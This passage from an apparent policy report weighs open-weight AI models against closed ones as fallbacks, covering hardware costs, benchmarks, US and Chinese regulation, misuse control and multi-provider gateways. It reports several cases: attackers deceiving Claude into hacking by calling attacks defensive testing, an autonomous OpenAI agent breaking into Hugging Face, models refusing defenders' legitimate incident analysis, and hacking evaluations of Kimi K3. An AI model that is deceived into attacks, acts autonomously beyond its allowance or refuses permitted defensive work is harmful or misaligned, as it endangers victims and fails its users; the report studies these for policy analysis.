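A model's licence can also limit its use as a fallback. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, released the model's weights on 27 July 2026, and anyone with the hardware may run them. But a company with revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can sell access to K3 as a cloud service. Almost every cloud platform is over that limit, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. The licence for an earlier model, K2, required only that very large commercial users display its name, as Willison (2026) notes. A clinic that runs K3 itself needs nothing more from Moonshot, but one that uses K3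 through a large cloud company depends on a contract that Beijing could press Moonshot to end and on a cloud company that Washington could press.

### What it takes to run one

The memory a model needs for its weights is

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each. An accelerator, the specialised processor that runs AI models, might have 192 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights would take at least 15 accelerators. The user's text would need additional working memory.

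All of K3 has to stay in memory, even though only about 104 billion of its weights, less than 4 per cent, are active for any one token (a short piece of text). Most of the weights are divided into 896 groups called experts, and K3 uses 16 of them for each token. The next token may need different experts, and fetching them from a disk each time would be far too slow.

Moonshot saves memory by publishing most of K3's weights at 4 bits. The files total 1.56 terabytes, rather than the 1.4 they would take if every weight were stored at 4 bits, because some have higher precision. The chipmaker AMD (2026) ran K3 on eight of its accelerators, each with 288 gibibytes of memory (about 309 gigabytes). The weights took up 191 gibibytes on each, and AMD calculated that a single request of a million tokens would add 14 more, leaving some memory to spare. However, AMD checked K3's answers only on 1,319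 school mathematics problems, limited requests to about 16,000 tokens and made no claim about speed.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more accelerators with fast connections between them, because K3 runs more efficiently on a large group. Eight are enough to run the model, but the larger group matters to an organisation that has to serve many people at once.

Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a cluster of 100,000 accelerators at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per accelerator. At that price, eight would cost $240,000 to $400,000 and 64 would cost $1.9 million to $3.2 million, excluding electricity and staff. Spread over five years, even the eight-accelerator machine costs $48,000 to $80,000 a year, while the company in the earlier example could justify spending only about $10,200 a year on a fallback. Buying hardware to run K3 makes sense for a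 bank or a large hospital group, or for several smaller organisations that share a machine, but rarely for one clinic.

Smaller models need much less. The table counts accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory, for the weights alone.

| Model | Weights | Size at 8 bits | Accelerators | Size at 4 bits | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 15 | 1,560 GB (as published) | 9 |
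| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 6 | 520 GB | 3 |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | 501 billion | 501 GB | 3 | 251 GB | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba) | 9 billion | 9 GB | 1 | 4.5 GB | 1 |

In practice K2.6 needs at least eight of Nvidia's older H100 accelerators, which have 80 gigabytes each, according to Local AI Master's *Kimi K2.6*. The smallest model in the table would fit on a good desktop computer. Reducing a model's weights to 4 bits after training can change its behaviour, as compression did with Perplexity's version of DeepSeek's R1. This should affect K3 less because Moonshot trained it to work at 4 bits.

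Most users will not buy the hardware to run open-weight models themselves. In July the Little Tech Association, a group of American technology start-ups, reported a survey of founders backed by the investor Y Combinator. Nearly half of the companies that replied ran most of their working AI on open-weight models, mainly through American hosting companies or on their own machines. Those that rely on a host can switch to another more easily than Fable's customers could replace Fable, because several companies can serve the same weights. But most of the hosts are under the authority of the American government.

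### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of the gap vary widely because people measure different things. In June, Nathan Lambert estimated it at six to nine months. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, says that GLM-5.2, by the Chinese company Z.ai, performs within one percentage point of leading American models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese founders think their country's shortage of computing power leaves it about two years behind. The two-year estimate describes China's industry as a whole, so it is a poor guide to the model a user could download today.

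Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the documentation published with the weights, compares the model's test scores with those of several others. All figures in the table are percentages, and higher is better. Claude Opus 4.8 is the older model that many of Anthropic's customers went back to in June.

| Test | Kimi K3 (open) | GLM-5.2 (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
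| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.3 | 82.7 | 84.6 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| Legal tasks (Harvey Lab-AA) | 94.6 | 91.0 | 91.1 | 93.6 | 87.2 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 67.5 | 46.2 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Legal research (Legal Research Bench) | 44.2 | 31.3 | 43.8 | 49.5 | 48.1 |
| Questions on large document collections (OfficeQA Pro) | 63.3 | 41.4 | 63.9 | 69.9 | 63.2 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 58.3 | – | 55.7 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
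| Research-level physics (CritPt) | 23.4 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 28.6 | 32.3 |

Moonshot's comparison covers 35 tests besides those of images and video. K3 scored higher than Opus 4.8 on 33 of them, and higher than Fable 5 on 13 of the 33 that have a Fable score. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June and Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, so an open model caught up with Fable within seven weeks on those 13 tests, but not on the other 20.

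Moonshot had a commercial interest in the comparison, chose the tests and ran some of them itself. Many of the differences are under one point. Fable's scores may also be understated, because its filters blocked some requests and a weaker model answered instead, which affected 35 per cent of tasks in one of the coding tests. Moonshot says K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users will notice. In July, K3 ranked third overall and first among open models on the Intelligence Index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Developers of closed models have since released stronger ones.

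The scores also undercut R Street's claim about GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was close to the American models on some tests, but it was 24 points behind Fable on DeepSWE, and that score came from Z.ai's own announcement.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order that shut down Anthropic's Fable. A programmer who switched from Fable to the best open model that week might have gone from a model scoring 70 on DeepSWE to one scoring about 46, and would have done better with Opus 4.8, which scored 59. Six weeks later, switching to K3 would have meant a drop of only a few points. The quality of the open fallback depends on when the withdrawal happens, which nobody can plan for.

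For the clinic's letters, the gap hardly matters. Woodward and Rogoyski reach the same conclusion about much routine cybersecurity work, such as sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to patch first. The gap matters most for long or difficult work where a small drop in reliability ruins the result, such as a large programming project, original research or searching software for unknown flaws. K3 was well behind the leading closed models in a British and American government test of hacking ability.

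A fallback can also fail in ways that scores do not measure. Moonshot warns that K3's output may become "highly unstable" if a user switches to it from another model mid-session, as a sudden withdrawal of that model would force users to do. The company advises starting a new session instead. It also warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions when an instruction is ambiguous, so users should set explicit limits before letting it act on its own.

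### Who makes the leading open models

By late 2026 most of the best open-weight models were Chinese, including Moonshot's K3 and Z.ai's GLM series. Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 by October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax also publish weights.

The main new American entrant is Reflection AI, a start-up that in early October released Beam, a model less than a fifth of K3's size. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in the company and was reportedly discussing a larger role, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Nvidia benefits whichever open model succeeds, because everyone who runs one needs chips. In November, a House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) still found that the United States lacked an open model that could compete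 with the Chinese ones on price and performance.

A European organisation that wants a fallback beyond the US government's reach will therefore probably choose a Chinese model. The organisation then gets the slanted answers described earlier and depends on China for the next version.

### The July 2026 debate in Washington

K3 alarmed American officials because it combined strong coding ability with low prices, downloadable weights and few safeguards. In July, reports appeared that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and two groups of companies objected within days of each other.

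The Little Tech Association wrote first, on 22 July, to Lutnick and the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. It wrote on behalf of 179 founders and member companies, including Y Combinator and the email provider Proton. The association wanted rules to depend on what a model can do, who uses it and how, rather than on whether its weights are public. It argued that American companies need strong domestic open models and continued access to foreign ones.

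The association also proposed that government and critical infrastructure could reasonably face stricter rules for using a model that a company in a hostile country controls or operates remotely. It said an American company that runs published weights on American machines should not face those rules, unless the foreign developer keeps some control or can see the data. This distinction would raise concerns about a clinic sending its notes to Moonshot's API, but not about a clinic running its own copy of K3.

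The second letter came from larger companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and the Linux Foundation. Woodward and Rogoyski date it 24 July, while CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) dates it 27 July and notes that it avoids mentioning China. The signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. They also called open weights a way to give Americans more control over the technology they rely on (Microsoft, 2026).

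Those companies have their own reasons to favour open models. Nvidia sells the chips, and Microsoft rents out computers on which customers can run them. The leading closed-model developers have the opposite incentive, since a cheap open model takes customers from them. None of them signed the letter as first published, and Axios reported on 22 July that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite to policymakers.

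OpenAI signed a few days later, according to *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, from the transatlantic think tank CEPA. So the closed developers did not hold a single, fixed position.

Much of the argument concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. American critics said that Chinese developers had built their models partly by distilling American ones. The signatories replied that every major laboratory uses the technique, and that the law should target actual theft and leave distillation alone. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic described industrial-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities, banned tens of thousands of accounts and urged other American providers to adopt similar defences. Anthropic said its measures had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. If Chinese developers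 do depend on such copying, those measures will widen the gap between open and closed models even without a ban.

### What Washington had done by the autumn

By mid-October the US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models from the commercial market or put their makers on the Entity List, which would have restricted American exports to those companies. White House adviser David Sacks suggested that companies' own defences against distillation could make government action less urgent.

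Congress was considering narrower limits. On 1 October two House members, Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or using models developed by "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. A Senate draft of the annual defence bill would set stricter limits for the Pentagon. It would exclude models from ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. It would also exclude "derivative models", which other developers make by adapting a listed model or training on its answers, and which would probably include Perplexity's decensored version of R1.

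The main test in these proposals is a model's origin, while the Little Tech Association would judge a model by who controls it now. This difference determines whether an American company with government customers could use K3 as a fallback. Under the proposals, a software vendor that hosts K3 on its own servers in Ohio and sends nothing to China could still lose its federal contracts. Woodward and Rogoyski see a wider danger in such rules. If the country that can withdraw the closed models also decides which open models its companies and allies may use, one government could control both options for dependent countries.

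The House committee wants the federal government to build an American alternative and find out which Chinese models are already running in the economy, because much of that use is hard to track. Its report compares these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, but removing it later cost billions of dollars. A writer in Lawfare makes a similar comparison for poorer countries and adds that weights are useless without the technology around them. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain bargaining power over its telecoms network.

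The comparison is weaker for a downloaded model than for a telephone network. A user can run the model offline, test it against others and replace it without digging up cables. The committee's stronger point is that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. The experiment with secretly loyal models described earlier gives some support to that worry.

### Signs that China may restrict its own releases

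Users of Chinese weights also depend on Beijing, which was reconsidering its position at the same time. In July, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). Cheung and Wang describe an emerging three-tier system in which companies could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

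On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but not foreign use through APIs, websites or apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry asked for comments by 15 November but told exporters to register some transfers immediately. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported a ban on exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

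The American order in Lutnick's June letter cut off people who used a model remotely, while China's draft would leave remote use alone and control the transfer of the model itself. A government can cut off remote users after they sign up, but not people who already have the weights. Someone relying on K3 as a fallback would therefore keep the current version but might never receive the next one.

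There is little evidence so far of an actual clampdown. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that Chinese open releases have continued even though people have predicted their end since January 2025. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights help China compensate for its shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers models to design for. These reasons for Beijing to allow open releases would weaken if China's chips or models improved enough.

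### Where governments can still act after publication

Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. Cheung and Wang say that American law has no tool for regulating weights that are already public. Governments can still act on the things around those weights.

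| Where a government can act | Example from 2026 | Effect on someone who already has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's next release | China's draft export controls | This copy still works, but there may be no successor |
| The developer's access to chips | US rule of 16 November | This copy still works, but later versions may be weaker |
| The user's access to chips | Licences for sales to five more countries, in the same rule | Existing machines keep running, but replacements may be hard to get |
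| The user's customers | China FIREWALL Act and the defence bill (proposals) | The model still works, but using it may cost federal contracts |
| Hosting companies | No US ban by mid-October | The user needs a machine of its own |

The November rule is the most forceful of these. It blocks Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, a loophole they had relied on, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that it also limits sales to outside data centres in countries under arms embargoes. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* attributes the developers' troubles to this rule and to American companies' defences against distillation. Washington can therefore reduce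 the quality of future open models without restricting those already published, which would also harm users outside both countries.

Hosting companies are the easiest place for a government to control access to open-weight models. The Little Tech Association itself observed that most people will reach the largest open models through specialised hosts, which can verify customers, keep logs and limit use. A government could use the same checks to exclude a class of customers, and any excluded organisation without its own machines would then be as exposed as Fable's users were in June.

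## What open weights give up in the control of misuse

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used its coding agent against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how the attackers, whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to the Chinese state, tricked the model by presenting the attacks as defensive testing. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic could see the campaign because the attackers had to send their requests through its service. If they had run downloaded weights on their own computers, no provider would have seen the requests.

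A provider needs control over its model to stop people who misuse it, but a government that can press the provider can turn the same control against lawful users. Anthropic can close a hospital's account as well as a hacker's. It can withdraw a model it finds dangerous, but in June 2026 it withdrew two that its customers wanted, because the Commerce Department's order left it little choice. A provider that publishes a model's weights gives up this control entirely, so the government can't use it to cut off the hospital, and the provider can't use it to stop the hacker.

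### What a provider loses when it publishes weights

| Power over a closed model | Use against criminals | Use by a state against lawful users | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse requests | Block help with an attack | Block lawful topics | The provider cannot enforce refusals |
| Monitor use | Spot abuse and trace it to an account | Collect what users type | The provider sees nothing |
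| Suspend accounts | Shut out a criminal | Shut out a critic or a foreign customer | There are no accounts to close |
| Update the model | Fix a weakness for everyone at once | Change everyone's answers | Each user decides whether to install the new version |
| Withdraw the model | Stop a dangerous model | Stop a useful one | Nobody can recall the copies |

Publishing the weights of a dangerous model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by UK AISI, the British government's AI testers. People with the right skills can remove a published model's safeguards, although the safeguards still deter some who lack the skill or patience.

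Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people who run a model themselves can remove the marks that identify text or images as AI-generated. They also warn that one flaw in a popular open model can spread to many products built on it. The framework carries some weight as an admission because Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, wrote it with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

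Providers' controls on closed models sometimes fail too. The 2025 attackers got past Claude's safeguards by lying to it, and Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable's. Gomes points out that customers can also weaken a closed model's safeguards if the provider lets them train it further.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and released their results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot published the weights. They updated the results in August.

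The table gives the results of two tests from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Its 41 tasks use recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and UK AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

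| Measure | Kimi K3 (open) | GLM-5.2 (open) | Most capable closed models in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks where the model could run its own code on the target | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed the whole network attack | 1 of 10 | – | 6 or 7 of 10 |

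K3 was the strongest open model in the test but clearly weaker than the best closed ones. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Only four publicly released models had completed it before, and all were closed. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own once someone directs it to do so and gives it a way in. Ten attempts are too few to show how often this would work, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from less than 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

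The simulated network was also easier than many real ones. It had no active defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contained a route its designers had deliberately built in. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone.

The comparison used closed American models with their safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. The public gets those models with safeguards on, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of ability, but it probably overstates how much more an ordinary criminal could get from a closed model than from K3.

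The security company Irregular later reached a similar result with different tests. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 succeeded at some long, multi-stage attacks in a set where GLM-5.2 had completed none, but it produced no verified solutions in a harder set.

Closed models' lead in hacking gives defenders time to prepare. UK AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, while open models released during most of 2025 were six to ten months behind. Defenders with access to the best closed models have only a few months to find and fix flaws before others may have the same abilities without safeguards. UK AISI cautions that the GLM-5.2 result cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the larger jump that closed models made in April 2026.

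Open models are also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek made less progress. Low prices matter most to an attacker who plans to try many targets and needs to succeed against only a few.

### Biological risk and known cases of misuse

A company can often fix a software flaw within days, but protecting a population against a new disease takes much longer. The evidence on biological misuse is less direct, however. Tse and colleagues cite research in which testers adapted open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and compared them with other open and closed models, to estimate how much danger this adds. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that open models already seem to match or surpass closed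 ones in some domains, and warns that misuse becomes a more serious concern as they improve. But a model's test scores are weak evidence of whether an untrained person could make a biological weapon, which would take materials, equipment and practice.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that leading developers and government testers now treat a future major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists as a credible concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, so the dispute is mainly about the few most capable open models.

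Counting known cases would make closed models look worse than open ones. Anthropic could publish a detailed account of the 2025 campaign because it had the records. After an attack with downloaded weights, investigators would have to work backwards from the victims' computers and might never learn which model the attackers used.

A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, shows how a provider's controls can also obstruct defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had got into parts of its systems. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own unreleased models, which it was testing with reduced safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff asked frontier models to analyse the attacker's commands through commercial APIs, but the models refused because the material looked like an attack.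 The staff then used GLM-5.2, running on their own machines, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This is one company's account, and it did not name the providers whose models refused. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model of one's own for such emergencies.

In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, argues that wide access favours defenders because they are more numerous and better coordinated than attackers. Mozilla's Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in one release after Anthropic gave it early access to Mythos Preview. But his own figures show that fixing flaws is a bottleneck. By late May, open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to their projects, or 6 per cent. Firefox also got its help from a closed model under a special arrangement, so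 the example supports giving defenders access more than it supports publishing weights.

### When publication is worth the risk

Open weights protect users from political withdrawal and make misuse harder to stop. Publishing a model is worthwhile on these two grounds if

p × H × s > M

where p is the yearly chance of a political withdrawal of the closed models people rely on, H is the harm such a withdrawal would do, s is the share of that harm the open model would prevent, and M is the yearly harm from the extra misuse that publication would allow.

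Suppose a provider's withdrawal of service would cost users $2 billion, has a one-in-five chance of happening each year, and would do 75 per cent less harm if an open model were available. Publishing the model's weights then saves an expected $300 million a year. If publishing them also adds a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe, the expected cost is $50 million a year, and publishing is worthwhile. If the added chance is one in 1,000, the expected cost is $500 million a year, and publishing is not worthwhile. These figures are invented, but the decision depends on the added chance of catastrophe, and nobody can reliably tell one in 10,000 from one in 1,000.

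Both sides of the comparison should count only what publication changes. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, M is close to zero. If customers can return to an older closed model, as Fable's customers returned to Opus 4.8, s is small too. The formula leaves out other benefits of open weights, such as privacy, research and competition.

None of the four terms has a reliable measurement. The June 2026 order is the only worldwide political withdrawal of a leading AI model so far, and one case is too few to estimate p. Nobody has added up the total harm even from that withdrawal. Test scores give a rough idea of s for a particular job, but s also depends heavily on whether users have prepared to switch. Tests such as the K3 evaluation show what a model can do for an attacker, but M depends on how many people would use it for attacks, how often they would succeed and what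 they could have done without it.

A developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot withdraw a published one. Suppose the yearly cost of misuse from publication, M, is equally likely to be $50 million or $500 million, and the developer would learn which within a year. If publication saves $300 million a year, publishing now and keeping the model available for five years has an expected net benefit of $125 million. Waiting a year and publishing only if M turns out to be low has an expected net benefit of $500 million over the remaining four years. Waiting is therefore better, even though publishing now also has a positive expected benefit. The advantage of waiting shrinks if the developer learns little during the year or if the model is out of date as a fallback by then.

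Commey uses a more detailed model to compare controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Much depends on how quickly each group of attackers or defenders could get an equivalent AI model elsewhere. A well-funded spy agency might steal one, copy one or use a foreign release, while a small security team might have to wait. Withholding a model can then delay defenders longer than the attackers it was meant to stop. But opportunistic criminals usually have few other ways to get one, so withholding does delay them.

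Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each came out best under some of them. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of the combinations, early access for defenders in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is right. With a wider range of assumptions, controlled access came out best almost as often as open weights with safeguards (32.3 against 33.4 per cent).

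Commey's model includes political pressure on providers only as part of an assumed figure for the drawbacks of controlled access, which also covers security breaches and outages. Controlled access came out best in 25.8 per cent of combinations when that figure was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 12.7 per cent when it was in the highest quarter. Even a rough estimate of political risk could therefore change which policy looks best. Commey also lists six unmeasured quantities, including how long capable attackers need to find a substitute and how much harm comes from attackers who could act only if an AI model were public.

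### Whether restriction moves misuse elsewhere

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models may undermine safety. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, and many lack the chips to run one. Gomes expects that if these countries lose open weights and get nothing in their place, some users will turn to unapproved tools, some will depend more on foreign clouds, and some will move to providers outside Western rules. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI, and the risk might hardly fall.

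He cites a 2025 survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools, and a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither shows how much misuse a restriction prevents. An employee who pastes a report into a forbidden chatbot is not planning an attack, and smugglers may deliver far fewer chips than an open market would.

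The argument is stronger for lawful users, who lose the most when they have no alternative, than for dangerous users, because a restriction can still delay those with few other routes. Gomes accepts that a government could track more activity by pairing restrictions with subsidised, monitored cloud services. That would reduce displacement, but users would again depend on a provider that a state could pressure.

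### Designs between closed and open

Several designs are meant to keep some control over misuse without leaving users wholly dependent on a provider. They differ in who a government could still pressure.

A developer can delay publication so that defenders get the model first. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and opened its API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues. A delay gives defenders a real head start only if they put protection in place before attackers obtain an equivalent model and before the weights come out. Commey gives the probability of this as

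P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the delay in years, 1/μ is the average time defenders need, and 1/λ is the average time attackers need to find a substitute. With Commey's illustrative values, defenders take about five months and attackers about a year. A delay of 264 days, the time OpenAI took to publish the largest version of its GPT-2 model, gives defenders a 66 per cent chance of a head start. A delay of 11 days, the time between K3's announcement and the release of its weights, gives them a 7 per cent chance. If defenders take two years and attackers three months, even an endless delay gives defenders only an 11 per cent chance. A government can press the developer to prolong the delay or cancel publication, but only until the weights come out.

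Another option is to give copies of the weights only to approved organisations. A hospital group or power company with its own copy would be about as safe from a remote shutdown as the Pentagon is with Claude Gov, and the public would not have the model. But somebody would have to choose the organisations, and a government could press the developer to leave out its opponents. The weights would also be hard to keep secret, because one leak would make them public for good. If 100 organisations held copies and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 63 per cent.

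Tse and colleagues consider hosting companies and download sites the main remaining points of control once a model's weights are public. Hosts' checks on their customers work best for very large models such as K3, because few criminals can afford the machines to run them. These checks don't stop someone who runs a small model on a desktop computer, or a state with its own data centre. Download sites are an unreliable place to enforce a licence, since people upload modified copies without the original restrictions.

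Governments have also noticed that hosting is a point of control. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reported in September that the Trump administration was considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Customers could get round such an order by using a host in a country that ignored it. An article in Tech Policy Press argues for broader restrictions, in which American safety reviews would cover open models and the government would ban those that fail. It also quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would mostly stop law-abiding Americans from using them.

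A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences, citing studies in which filtered models resisted harmful retraining far better than models corrected after training, and performed as well on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give the model the missing information, and researchers do not yet know which training material produces which abilities. A government cannot use filtering to control a model after publication, but before training, officials could press the developer to remove political facts along with dangerous ones, and every copy would then have the same gaps.

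Hardware could enforce rules on a model that anyone may download. Gomes proposes chips that can prove what software they are running, with limits on how much computing unapproved work may use, but acknowledges that older chips without these features are a problem, as is protecting civil liberties. Developers could also publish encrypted weights that run only on authorised machines, though Tse and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated the encryption methods on a frontier model.

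Hardware checks would also give a state more leverage than it has over AI providers today. Whoever held the keys could decide which models ran on a clinic's own computer, and a government with authority over the dominant chipmaker could press the company for that power. Gomes wants an international institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, to oversee the system. This could make it harder for one government to misuse the keys, but governments would have to create the institution and agree on who controls it before the chips came into wide use.

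## Using several providers and being able to switch

An organisation can also reduce its dependence on one provider by arranging to use several. This costs far less than buying the hardware for a large open-weight model, and it would have helped most of Fable's customers in June. It helps much less if a government sends the same order to all of the organisation's providers.

### From request to answer in a multi-vendor system

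Suppose the company that sells the clinic its letter-writing software no longer wants to rely on one model. It can put a gateway, a program that receives every AI request and decides where to send it, between its software and the providers. It can run the gateway itself with open-source software such as LiteLLM, which connects to more than 100 providers, or pay a service such as OpenRouter. A letter then takes this route:

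1. The vendor's software sends the notes and the instruction to the gateway in one format, whichever model will answer.
2. The gateway applies the vendor's rules about data. It might remove the patient's name and rule out any provider that the clinic's contract or privacy law excludes.
3. It chooses a model from those that remain.
4. An adapter rewrites the request for that provider's API. Anthropic's API, for example, takes standing instructions separately, while OpenAI's chat format puts them in the same list as the conversation.
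5. If the provider reports an error, turns the request away because it has received too many, or takes too long, the gateway tries the next model on a list called the fallback chain. After repeated failures it stops trying the first provider for a while, so that doctors do not wait for the same timeout again and again.
6. The gateway checks that the answer has the expected form, records which model wrote it and returns it.

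In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) built and tested a gateway that handles failures in broadly this way. In 750 simulated failures, it sent the whole conversation to the second provider, whose answers showed knowledge of earlier facts 99.2 per cent of the time. A version that passed on only the user's last message almost never did. The comparison favours their design, because they built the weaker version themselves and work for a company with its own gateway. They say that LiteLLM, another gateway, resends the identical request, which would include the conversation if the application had sent it. The risk of losing the conversation is greatest when the provider stores it and the application sends only the newest message.

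The rule for choosing a model in the third step can be simple. Some gateways use a router trained to predict which model will answer each request best. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared 10 routing methods on 33 models and found that several, including widely used commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. In the averages that *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) takes from that benchmark, the best single model scored 68.0, the best router 71.9, and a perfect choice for every question would have scored 91.6. An organisation that mainly wants continuity therefore loses little by using a fixed order of preference, and it also knows which model to test as the reserve.

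Gateways cause failures of their own. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a stress test in which 100 programs all retried at the same intervals after a brief fault, so together they kept exceeding the provider's limit. A quarter of the requests failed permanently. Longer, randomised waits solve this for one customer, but if service were withdrawn for political reasons, thousands of companies could switch to the same reserve provider within an hour, and that provider might ration access. In another test, the gateway lost parts of conversations while reporting every request as a success. Ordinary monitoring, which counts errors and delays, would miss this.

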